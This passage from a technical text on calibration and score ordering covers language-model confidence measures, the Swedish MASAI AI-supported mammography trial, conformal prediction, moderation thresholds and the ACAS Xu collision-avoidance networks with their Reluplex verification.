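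Kadavath and colleagues found that their models looked badly miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three different tests. The gaps between logits must therefore have stayed roughly proportional to those that would give calibrated probabilities. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no single temperature can repair.

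### When the first token is not the answer

Post-training also changes how responses begin. An assistant may start with "Sure" or decline to answer, and the letter probabilities then describe a response it would hardly ever give. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable letter at the first token with the answer the model went on to write. They tested six post-trained models, asked each question ten times with the options in different orders, and used a trained classifier to identify the written answers. The table shows the results on MMLU, where the prompt asked for a single letter.

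| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The first-token method underestimated every model's accuracy, but by much less than the rate of disagreement between the two methods might suggest. For the smallest Llama 2, the methods gave different answers to half the questions, yet their accuracies differed by only six percentage points. Many of the disagreements must have been between two wrong answers or have cancelled each other out. Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the letter logits reflect the model's actual answers.

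On 414 survey questions about public issues, disagreement between the first token and the written answer reached 66.2 percent for the smallest Llama 2. Refusals explained much of this, but a considerable share had other causes. One version of the prompt included a sample question with the answer C. The first token of the largest Llama 2 then favoured C about 85 percent of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

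The written answers of five of the six models also changed less when the options were reordered. *Look at the Text* (2024) similarly found that written answers were more robust where the two methods disagreed, and equally robust where they mostly agreed. All the models in the table date from 2023, and newer ones may follow instructions about format more reliably. Anyone who uses letter probabilities can check this by comparing the top letter with the written answer and checking the four letters' total probability before renormalising.

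### Calibration over meanings

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) treat a language model answering questions without lettered options as a classifier whose classes are meanings. They ask the model each question 50 times and group answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The most common meaning is the prediction, and its share of the 50 answers is the confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if these confidences match how often its predictions are right.

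Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on language models using trivia and mathematics questions. The models came from four families and had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

The researchers compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that calibration depended on the type of training. The base version and a version trained to imitate good responses, both of which learned by minimising cross-entropy, were better calibrated. A third version, also trained on preferences between pairs of responses, was significantly miscalibrated. In this comparison, training the model to follow instructions harmed calibration much less than changing the loss did.

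Nakkiran and colleagues partly explain why predicting tokens could give good probabilities for meanings. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence, like the one from 0.7 to 0.6 above, would lower its loss. They then assume that training finds any such improvement that is easy to learn. To make "Paris" less likely as an answer, the model has to change the probabilities of first tokens such as "Paris", "It's" and "The", since any of them could begin that answer. It can do this easily only if it can already predict, from the question alone, how often it will answer "Paris". The researchers have proved weaker versions of these later steps, but not the whole argument.

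They tested the argument by training small add-ons to five base models. Each add-on had to predict the model's distribution of final answers directly from a school mathematics question. The models tended to be well calibrated when the add-on learned this easily, as the argument predicts. The add-on failed mostly when the model reasoned step by step, because the answer then depended on work the model hadn't yet done.

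Nakkiran and colleagues also have an explanation for why base language models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about accuracy, so they often keep training while the loss on new images rises, as Guo and colleagues did with their 110-layer ResNet.

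Changing the temperature preserves the order of the tokens, but it can change the order of the classes when these are meanings. Suppose a model answers "Paris" in a single wording with a probability of 0.45, and "Lyon" in five wordings with 0.11 each, so "Lyon" leads by 0.55 to 0.45. If each wording is one token, a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities before renormalising them, and "Paris" then leads by 0.77 to 0.23. An application that runs a model at a low temperature to get its "most likely" answer can therefore miss the answer to which the model originally gave the most total probability.

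### Reasoning before answering

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), models gave their chosen option a higher probability when they reasoned first than when they answered directly. The increase was larger when the answer was wrong, and calibration got worse for most models.

When a model reasons before answering, its letter probabilities can be overconfident, partly because the letter follows text that already contains a conclusion. Suppose a model attempts a question ten times, concludes A seven times and C three times, and each time gives the letter it chose a probability of 0.99. That probability mostly measures whether the letter agrees with the reasoning just written. If A is correct, a single attempt has only a 70 percent chance of being right, well below 0.99.

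The share of attempts that agree can understate the chance that the most common answer is correct, even when the same model is overconfident by the other measure. For example, a share of 70 percent is too low if the most common answer to similar questions is nearly always right. Nakkiran and colleagues found this on school mathematics problems, where base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident because their most common answer was almost always correct but often had only a modest lead.

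*EpiCaR* (2026) asks the model after it has reasoned and answered whether the answer is correct, and computes

$$c = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

This is the same operation as renormalising over the answer letters, but with two classes. Like P(True), it concerns whether an answer is true. The resulting number still has to be checked against how often the answers are right.

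Training can also reward calibration directly. Suppose the model states a confidence $c$ and loses $(c - 1)^2$ if its answer is correct and $c^2$ if it is wrong. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected loss is

$$p(1 - c)^2 + (1 - p)c^2 = (c - p)^2 + p(1 - p),$$

which is lowest at $c = p$. Adding such a penalty to the reward gives the model a reason to report 0.6 instead of 1 when it is right 60 percent of the time.

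*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state a confidence before reasoning and another after it. The first should match how often the model solves the question over a group of attempts, and the second should reflect whether the answer it reached is correct. In the example with ten attempts, a good first confidence is 0.7. The second should ideally be near 1 for the attempts that ended in A and near 0 for those that ended in C.

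### Confidence stated in words

It is easy to ask a model how confident it is, but when it writes "90 percent", it is again predicting tokens. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) points out that this number may reflect training patterns, the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding reasoning rather than a calibrated internal probability.

Recent studies favour letter probabilities when models answer multiple-choice questions directly. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared measures of confidence on 1,000 questions in each of seven languages. Letter probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across repeated answers, then phrases such as "probably", which they converted to numbers using people's interpretations, and finally stated numbers. Post-training made letter probabilities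 better at separating right answers from wrong ones but worse calibrated, whereas it consistently improved the calibration of stated confidence.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared how well letter probabilities and stated confidence rank correct answers above wrong ones. Four models answered multiple-choice questions without extended reasoning and rated their confidence. The AUROC was 0.62 to 0.80 for letter probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. On one test, Google's Gemma 4 stated a confidence of 100 for more than 98 percent of its answers, which made its ratings nearly useless for ranking them.

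Kumaran then showed each model its own answer and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Letter probabilities predicted both about equally well in most cases.

This could be simply because the model withholds an answer whenever its stated confidence is below some threshold. Stated confidence would then predict the choice well even if it contained only noisy evidence about correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the letter probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted the choice, but predicted correctness barely better than chance. Stated confidence thus seems partly to measure how ready the model is to stand by an answer, whether or not it is right. Four reasoning models showed the same tendency.

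Reasoning can nevertheless improve stated confidence. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with counterparts that did not reason at length, on six datasets. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons, and became more so as they reasoned. The researchers attribute this to exploring alternatives and backtracking. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* reported instead that larger reasoning budgets led to overconfidence. It set the budget through the prompt, for instance by asking for two or three sentences of reasoning, so the two results may concern different kinds of reasoning. Neither result contradicts the finding that reasoning makes letter probabilities more extreme.

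For free-form answers, the comparison between token probabilities and stated confidence depends heavily on how the token probabilities are measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when they read its token probabilities. They tested five open models on four datasets. The table shows the averages, where the token score is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

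| Confidence measure | Average score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token score after the question alone | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Token score after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.702 |

Stated confidence ranked answers better than the first of the two token scores but worse than the second. The change in AUROC shows that the new context reordered the answers and didn't just rescale their scores. Most of the effect came from the instructions in the prompt, perhaps because a bare question doesn't indicate that a short answer should follow. Different prompts may therefore explain why studies disagree about whether token probabilities or stated confidence is better.

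### Which models provide token probabilities

Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read all its logits, but users of commercial models see only what the provider's interface returns. In 2023 GPT-3.5 Turbo returned only text, so Zheng and colleagues had to use its first written token. OpenAI later made token probabilities available for some models, and *I-CALM* (2026) used them to study GPT-4o mini. Terranova and colleagues reported in November 2026 that logits are often unavailable for the most advanced commercial models. According to Kumaran, stated confidence is the only available measure for many widely used models, with or without extended reasoning.

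Even when an interface provides probabilities, they may be too extreme to rank answers well. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) recorded a confidence of 1.0 for GPT-4o mini on 45.7 percent of MMLU questions and for GPT-4o on 22.7 percent. Recalibration gave GPT-4o an ECE of at most 4.8 percent on every test, but it can't rank answers with the same recorded confidence.

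Without token probabilities, a user can ask the same question many times and count the answers. This costs more and gives a rougher estimate. If the true share of an answer is 70 percent, 50 repetitions typically give an estimate within about six or seven percentage points of it. That many repetitions can rarely distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.999, although with only two possible answers, the gap between the logits is about 2.3 larger in the second case.

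## Breast-cancer screening and the choice of a threshold

Between April 2021 and December 2022, Sweden's screening programme randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of this trial, known as MASAI. The score affected how radiologists read more than 50,000 examinations, and the procedure did not require anyone to treat it as a probability.

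### What a score of 10 means

The system was Transpara 1.7.0, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. It uses convolutional networks to look for suspicious calcifications and soft-tissue lesions in each view of the breast. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography*, Transpara gives findings raw scores from 0 to 98 and converts the highest into a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination. ScreenPoint doesn't share the software, so outsiders can't trace a score back to the networks' logits.

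In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's first safety analysis, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the score as "calibrated" because ScreenPoint adjusted the scale so that about a tenth of screening examinations would fall on each score. They don't mean that the scores match observed frequencies. A filing with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reproduced in Innolitics' *Transpara 1.7.2*, uses a slightly different definition, dividing only the mammograms without cancer into tenths. The difference hardly matters because cancer is so rare in screening. Under either definition, a score of 10 gives information about input order, since it places an examination among the most suspicious tenth.

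The table shows how often radiologists found cancer at each score among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. It splits the top score at 9.8 on a finer version of the scale, a cut-off the researchers chose to pick out the most suspicious 1 percent.

| Score | Share of examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76.2% | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 7.8% | 7 | 2.2 |
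| 9 | 8.0% | 23 | 7.2 |
| 10, below 9.8 | 6.0% | 72 | 30 |
| 10, at least 9.8 | 1.2% | 136 | 278 |

The order of the scores is very informative, but nobody could guess from the scores how common cancer was at each one. Cancer was about three times as common at a score of 9 as at 8, and ten times as common at 10 as at 9. Even at 10, only about 7 percent of the women had a cancer that the radiologists found.

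The distribution of scores also differed from what was expected. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), gave about 10 percent as the expected share of high-risk examinations, but 7.2 percent scored 10 and 21 percent scored 1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.7 gave 10.1 percent of 117,709 Norwegian examinations a score of 10. The Norwegian women were aged 50 to 69 and the Swedish women 40 to 80, and the two programmes used different makes of mammography machine.

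Counting the cancers at each score can turn such a score into a probability. But the Swedish counts omit cancers that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists knew the scores. Larsen and colleagues used examinations that two radiologists had read without AI, and also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. For scores from 1 to 7, screening found 0.4 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and adding interval cancers raised the rate to 1.2. For a score of 10, the rate rose only from 54 to 61. Counting only the cancers found at screening would therefore understate the risk by a factor of about three at low scores, where false reassurance does the most harm.

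A score can also change when the same breast is X-rayed again. For *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026) X-rayed an artificial breast containing a lesion that radiologists considered highly suspicious. Over five exposures at typical clinical settings, Transpara 2.1 gave the lesion raw scores from 33 to 56, averaging 42. According to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, ScreenPoint's boundary between low and intermediate risk is between 42 and 43, so repeating the X-ray could change the category. Scores for real breasts may behave differently, since the network presumably learned from very few artificial ones, but a raw score near a boundary deserves some caution.

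### What the trial compared

In the AI group, one radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, could switch on marks around suspicious areas after a first look without them. The researchers told them to recall women with scores of at least 9.8 for further tests, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

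The table combines results from Gommers and colleagues with results from an earlier report on the same women, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
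| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. It rose by almost seven percentage points, while the number of readings fell by 44 percent and false positives hardly changed. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20 percent, as it was designed to do, but it didn't establish a reduction.

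Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would probably have gone undetected for at least two years. Finding them early may save lives, though some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless.

None of these results measures the accuracy of the score by itself. The AI did not score the control group's examinations, and radiologists made every decision about whom to recall. They recalled only 38.9 percent of the women with scores of at least 9.8. Lång and colleagues also wanted the score to influence the radiologists, who they expected would raise fewer false alarms at low scores, knowing cancer was rare there, and miss fewer cancers at high scores, knowing it was common. The improvement could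 have come from allocating second readings, showing the scores, marking suspicious areas or some combination of these. The sensitivity of 80.5 percent describes the whole procedure with these radiologists, so another hospital can't assume it will get the same result by installing the software.

The Norwegian study is better evidence about the score, because the original readings did not involve AI. The AUROC, the probability that an examination with cancer scores higher than one without, was 0.949 for cancers found at screening and 0.908 when interval cancers were included. With version 1.7, 87 percent of the cancers found at screening and 45 percent of the interval cancers received a score of 10.

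### Filling a fixed number of readings

Suppose a hospital has enough radiologists to read every examination once and 4,000 examinations twice. It can rank the examinations by score and give the top 4,000 a second reading. This is selective prediction with a second radiologist taking the uncertain cases, and it needs only the input order. Squaring every score or doubling every logit would not change which 4,000 women get a second reading.

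The workload in the trial follows almost entirely from such shares, so a manager could have predicted the saving without knowing how many women had cancer. The 53,043 first readings, 3,800 second readings and roughly 4,000 readings in consensus meetings, where two radiologists reassess a difficult case, make up all but a few hundred of the total. Most of the rest were second readings of examinations that the software failed to score.

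But the ranking has to be comparable across all the examinations in the queue. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran another company's AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme that used three makes of machine. They first chose one cut-off for all three makes, then a separate one for each.

| Machine | Flagged, common cut-off | Cancers flagged | Flagged, separate cut-offs | Cancers flagged |
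|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 8.4% | 77.1% |

Cancers found at screening had a median score of 75 on the Siemens machine and 28 on the Philips one. If all women were ranked together by score, many with cancer who were X-rayed on the Philips machine would therefore rank behind healthy women X-rayed on the others. Recalibrating all the scores with one increasing function can't correct this. Using a separate cut-off for each machine reduced the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6 to 12.7 percent overall and caught slightly more cancers, though the Philips machine still had the worst results. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of separate cut-offs, because Blum and colleagues chose and tested them on the same mammograms, and only 35 of the cancers came from the Philips machine.

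*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites. The study found that the new examinations differed enough from the earlier ones to require a new threshold.

A software update can also change how examinations are ranked while barely changing the overall figures. When Larsen and colleagues replaced version 1.7 with 2.1, the share of examinations with a score of 10 rose from 10.1 to 10.7 percent, and the share of these in which screening found a cancer rose from 5.4 to 5.5 percent. But 58 of the 737 cancers found at screening moved up to a score of 10, and 11 moved down from it. The new version ranked these cancers better on the whole, but among interval cancers 23 moved up and 24 moved down.

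### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A fixed number of readings doesn't settle whether a particular woman should come back for more tests. That depends on how likely she is to have cancer and on how bad each kind of error would be. Let $p$ be the probability of cancer, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss, with correct decisions costing nothing. Recalling her has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and not recalling her has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Recall is the better choice when

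$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}.$$

In terms of log-odds the rule is even simpler:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} > -\log\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}}.$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a probability of 1 percent, or a logit of $-\log 99$, about −4.6. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50 percent, or a logit of zero. Knowing which class ranks first is enough only in that case. Dyrland and colleagues give an example where a false alarm is worse than a miss, because the only treatment for a disease would seriously harm a healthy patient. A doctor might then be right to send home someone with a 70 percent chance of having the disease. By the formula, this is right if treating a healthy patient is more than 7/3 times as bad as leaving a sick one untreated.

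Suppose a network ranks all women perfectly, but its logits are twice as large as the true log-odds. A cut-off of −4.6 on the network's logit then corresponds to true log-odds of −2.3, or a probability of about 9 percent. The hospital believes it is recalling every woman with a risk above 1 percent, but it misses those with a risk between 1 and 9 percent. A woman with a true risk of 5 percent has log-odds of −2.9. The network gives her a logit of −5.9, which the hospital reads as a risk of 0.3 percent, so it sends her home. Measured in units of one false alarm, the expected harm of sending her home is 0.05 × 99, or 4.95, compared with 0.95 for recalling her.

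If the logits are instead half as large as they should be, the same cut-off corresponds to a true risk of about 1 in 9,800, and the hospital recalls nearly everyone. Neither error would change the AUROC. A temperature of 2 would correct logits that are twice as large as they should be, and a temperature of 0.5 would correct logits that are half as large.

The base rate also matters, because changing it shifts every woman's log-odds by the same amount. In the FDA (2024) filing for Transpara 2.1, cancer cases made up 1,350 of the 10,207 examinations (about 13 percent) in ScreenPoint's main test set, compared with 0.8 percent in the Norwegian data. A score calibrated to that test set would show a risk of about 16 percent for a woman whose true risk in screening was 1 percent, even if cancers looked the same in both datasets.

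The Swedish trial used a share rule, with an instruction to recall the "highest 1 percent." A cost rule would instead recall every woman whose risk is above a cost-based threshold, such as 1 percent. Among the women in the trial's highest 1 percent, the radiologists found cancer in 28 percent. By the frequencies in the table above, recalling everyone with a risk above 1 percent based on the score alone would have meant recalling all the women with a score of 10, more than three times as many as the radiologists recalled in total. The radiologists did better by looking at the images, which contained more information than the score. If cancer becomes more common, the share rule still recalls the same number of women, while the cost rule recalls more.

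Hospitals usually have more than two options. Dyrland and colleagues argue that in medicine the possible decisions typically don't correspond one to one with the classes. They would list the value of each decision for each true class, weight these values by the class probabilities and choose the decision with the best expected result. Suppose a hospital can also order an ultrasound scan, which misses a tenth of cancers and never raises a false alarm. If a false alarm still costs 1 and a miss 99, and the scan costs 0.2, the expected costs are $99p$ for sending the woman home, $0.2 + 9.9p$ for the scan and $1 - p$ for recalling her directly. Sending her home is best below a risk of 0.22 percent, the scan is best from there up to 7.3 percent, and direct recall is best above that. These two thresholds replace the single one of 1 percent, and the hospital needs probabilities that are accurate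 around both, which a ranking can't supply.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a cut-off with a guarantee, even when the scores are badly calibrated. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s. Suppose a hospital wants to flag at least 90 percent of cancers. It sorts the scores of 199 women with cancer whose images the network did not train on, and uses the 20th lowest score as the cut-off. It then flags every new examination that scores at or above the cut-off.

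The proof needs only counting. Put a new woman with cancer together with the 199 earlier ones. If nothing distinguishes her from them in advance, her score is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks, leaving ties aside. It falls below the cut-off only if it is among the 20 lowest, and the chance of that is 20/200, or 10 percent. In general, with $n$ earlier cases and an acceptable miss rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $k$-th lowest score, where $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down, and

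$$P(\text{a new cancer scores below the cut-off}) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The argument works for a logit, a probability or a score from 1 to 10, because it uses only the order of the scores. It works even if the scores are random, but the hospital would then flag 90 percent of the cancers by flagging about 90 percent of all women. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of 199 earlier cases. For any one set, the true detection rate is typically within about two percentage points of 90 percent.

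Exchangeability is the assumption that the new case could equally well have come anywhere among the earlier ones. It holds if all the cases are independent draws from the same source. It can fail when the machine changes. In the Swiss results, a cut-off that caught 90.5 percent of cancers on the Siemens machine caught only 65.7 percent on the Philips one. It can also fail, less obviously, because of how a hospital collects its earlier cases. In the Norwegian data, a cut-off at a score of 10 catches 87 percent of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but only 78 percent when interval cancers are included. A hospital that used only cancers found at screening would therefore overestimate the share its cut-off catches.

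Calibration also requires exchangeability, which is why it needs cases from outside the training data. Conformal prediction works without calibrated scores but, like calibration, needs labelled cases that resemble future ones.

Conformal prediction more often returns a set of classes for each input and guarantees that the set contains the true class in, say, 95 percent of cases. In screening, a procedure can meet this guarantee without detecting any cancer. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a procedure that always returns "no cancer" is right 99.4 percent of the time and misses every cancer. Setting the cut-off using only women with cancer, as above, prevents this.

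Even then, the 90 percent guarantee is an average over all women with cancer. The procedure might catch 96 percent of cancers in the three quarters of these women whose breasts are easier to X-ray, and only 72 percent in the rest. The guarantee also doesn't give the probability that a flagged woman has cancer, which depends on how many healthy women are flagged too. Among 1,000 women, 6 of them with cancer, the cut-off flags 5.4 of the cancers on average. If it also flags a tenth of the healthy women, a flagged woman's risk is about 5 percent, but if it flags three tenths of them, her risk is under 2 percent. The guarantee is the same in both cases, so a doctor weighing a biopsy against waiting still needs the probability.

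### Filtering harmful messages

The same distinction applies to language models that filter harmful content. In *Safety-Flag*, temperature scaling left the models' ranking of items unchanged, so it would make no difference to a team of moderators that can check only the 500 most suspicious messages each day.

Calibration matters for a filter that blocks messages automatically. Suppose that letting a harmful message through is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, so the filter should block any message whose probability of being harmful is above 10 percent. The filter gives a message with a logit of −3 a probability of 4.7 percent and lets it through. If the filter is overconfident and its logits should be divided by a temperature of 2, the corrected logit is −1.5 and the probability is 18 percent, so the filter should block the message.

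Exchangeability is harder to defend for a message filter than for breast-cancer screening, because people can reword a harmful message until it scores low enough to pass, whereas tumours don't change their appearance in response to the hospital's cut-off. A cut-off or temperature fitted on last month's messages may then fail on the reworded harmful messages, which matter most.

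## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks and rules about the order of scores

In ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, the scores already account for how bad the possible outcomes are, whereas a screening programme has to combine a probability of cancer with a separate judgement of how bad a miss or a false alarm would be. Engineers computed a score for each of five possible advisories in millions of situations, then trained neural networks to reproduce those scores. Leino and colleagues used an early prototype of these networks as their main example when they proposed that safety rules should constrain only the order of a network's outputs, not their values.

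### Compressing a table of scores

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the table and the networks. The ownship is the aircraft that carries the system, and the intruder is the other aircraft. Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance between the two aircraft, the direction of the intruder, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system can advise either "clear of conflict", which calls for no turn, or a left or right turn that is weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

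The table scores each advisory by how well the encounter should go if the aircraft follows it, counting both collisions and needless alerts. A score therefore estimates an advisory's value, not a belief that it is the "true" class. The gap between two scores is the difference in value between the advisories, on a scale set by the penalties used to build the table, whereas in a classifier trained on cross-entropy it would be a log-odds.

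After the engineers thinned out the table by a factor of 180, it still covered 120 million situations and took up more than 2 gigabytes. Older certified aircraft computers can't hold that much, and Julian and colleagues wanted something under 120 megabytes. A single large network needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. They replaced the large network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five quantities as input and produces five scores. Only one network has to run in any situation, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

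### Why the designers needed both order and values

If the system knew the exact situation, it could simply choose the advisory with the best score. But its sensors are imperfect, so it works with a set of possible states $s$, each with a weight $b(s)$, and chooses the advisory $a$ with the highest weighted average:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the score of advisory $a$ in state $s$.

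Julian and colleagues rejected cross-entropy because the system averages the network's outputs over several states. A network trained with cross-entropy would learn which advisory is best in each state, but its outputs would not have to match the scores in the table. It could therefore be right in every individual state and still give the wrong advisory after averaging.

They also found plain squared error inadequate, because the best two advisories often have nearly the same score. Suppose the table scores a left turn 10 and a right turn 9.5. A network that outputs 9.6 and 9.9 has the same squared error as one that outputs 10.4 and 9.1, but only the first puts the turns in the wrong order. When the table advised a turn, a network trained on squared error gave the same advisory only 72 to 74 percent of the time.

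They used an asymmetric loss, which multiplies the squared error when the network underestimates the score of the best advisory or overestimates the score of another. The multiplier for the best advisory is four times as large because there are four others. In the example, this loss penalizes the outputs 9.6 and 9.9 more than 10.4 and 9.1. Agreement with the table on turns rose to 90–94 percent, and the outputs remained close to the table's scores.

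ACAS Xu also relies on the size of the gaps between scores, because engineers tune it by adding "online costs" to them. For example, after a strong turn they lower the scores of weaker advisories so that the alert doesn't end too early. As a side effect, the asymmetric loss tends to widen the gap between the best advisory and the runner-up. In the example, the gap grows from 0.5 in the table to 1.3 in the network, so an online cost of 1 would reverse the table's order but not the network's. In simulations, the networks reversed the direction of a turn more often than the table did. Julian and colleagues reduced the problem by adding the online costs to the table before working out which advisory the loss should treat as best.

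They also removed a penalty from the training data. In some situations this penalty abruptly lowers the table's score for "clear of conflict" by about 15 points, and networks are bad at learning such jumps. The final system adds the penalty back to the network's output, which makes sense only if that output is on the same scale as the table. The table below gives results from 10 million simulated encounters.

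| System | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|
| Score table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| Penalty removed from training data | 1.56 | 4.4% |
| Online costs also used in training | 1.45 | 3.1% |

The final networks led to about as few near-collisions as the table did. The last two improvements came from considering how the rest of the system uses the networks' outputs, without changing the networks' size or the scores they were meant to represent.

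### The ten properties

Simulations can't cover every situation, so Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tried to prove that the networks always behave sensibly under certain conditions. The hidden units in these networks are ReLUs. If we knew which of them were passing on their input and which were outputting zero, the network would be linear, and we could use linear programming to check whether any input breaks a given rule. With 300 hidden units per network, there are $2^{300}$ combinations. The Reluplex algorithm avoids checking most of them by leaving a unit undecided until the search requires a choice. It looks for an input that breaks the rule, and if it can rule out every input, the rule holds. It uses ordinary computer arithmetic, so rounding errors leave a small gap in the proofs.

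Papers on ACAS Xu differ on whether high or low scores are better. Julian and colleagues describe the highest score as the best. Katz and colleagues treat scores as costs, so the lowest is best, and Leino and colleagues reverse the scores again, so the highest is best. The next table gives ranks instead, with "first" meaning the advisory that the network recommends.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result |
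|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Cost of clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, 4 ran out of time |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict is not last | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Clear of conflict is not first | Proved for 42 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower than the ownship | Clear of conflict is not first | Proved for 42 |
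| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right is first | Proved for 1 |
| 6 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict is first | Proved for 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Neither strong turn is first | 1 ran out of time |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left is first | Violated by 1 |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left is first | Proved for 1 |
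| 10 | Intruder far away, previous advisory strong left | Clear of conflict is first | Proved for 1 |

Of the ten properties, only property 1 limits a raw score, and the other nine concern order. Properties 1 and 2 both apply when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the ownship is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. Doing nothing should be a good choice there, which property 1 expresses as a limit on a raw score and property 2 as a rule about order.

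The limit on the raw score held wherever Reluplex finished, although the proofs took about 110 hours of computing. The rule about order failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but Katz and colleagues report that this later turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. A rule about order can therefore misstate what the system should do, as can a limit on a score. The violation of property 8, however, was a real error, because the network's output did not match the table it was supposed to reproduce.

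### Ordering constraints

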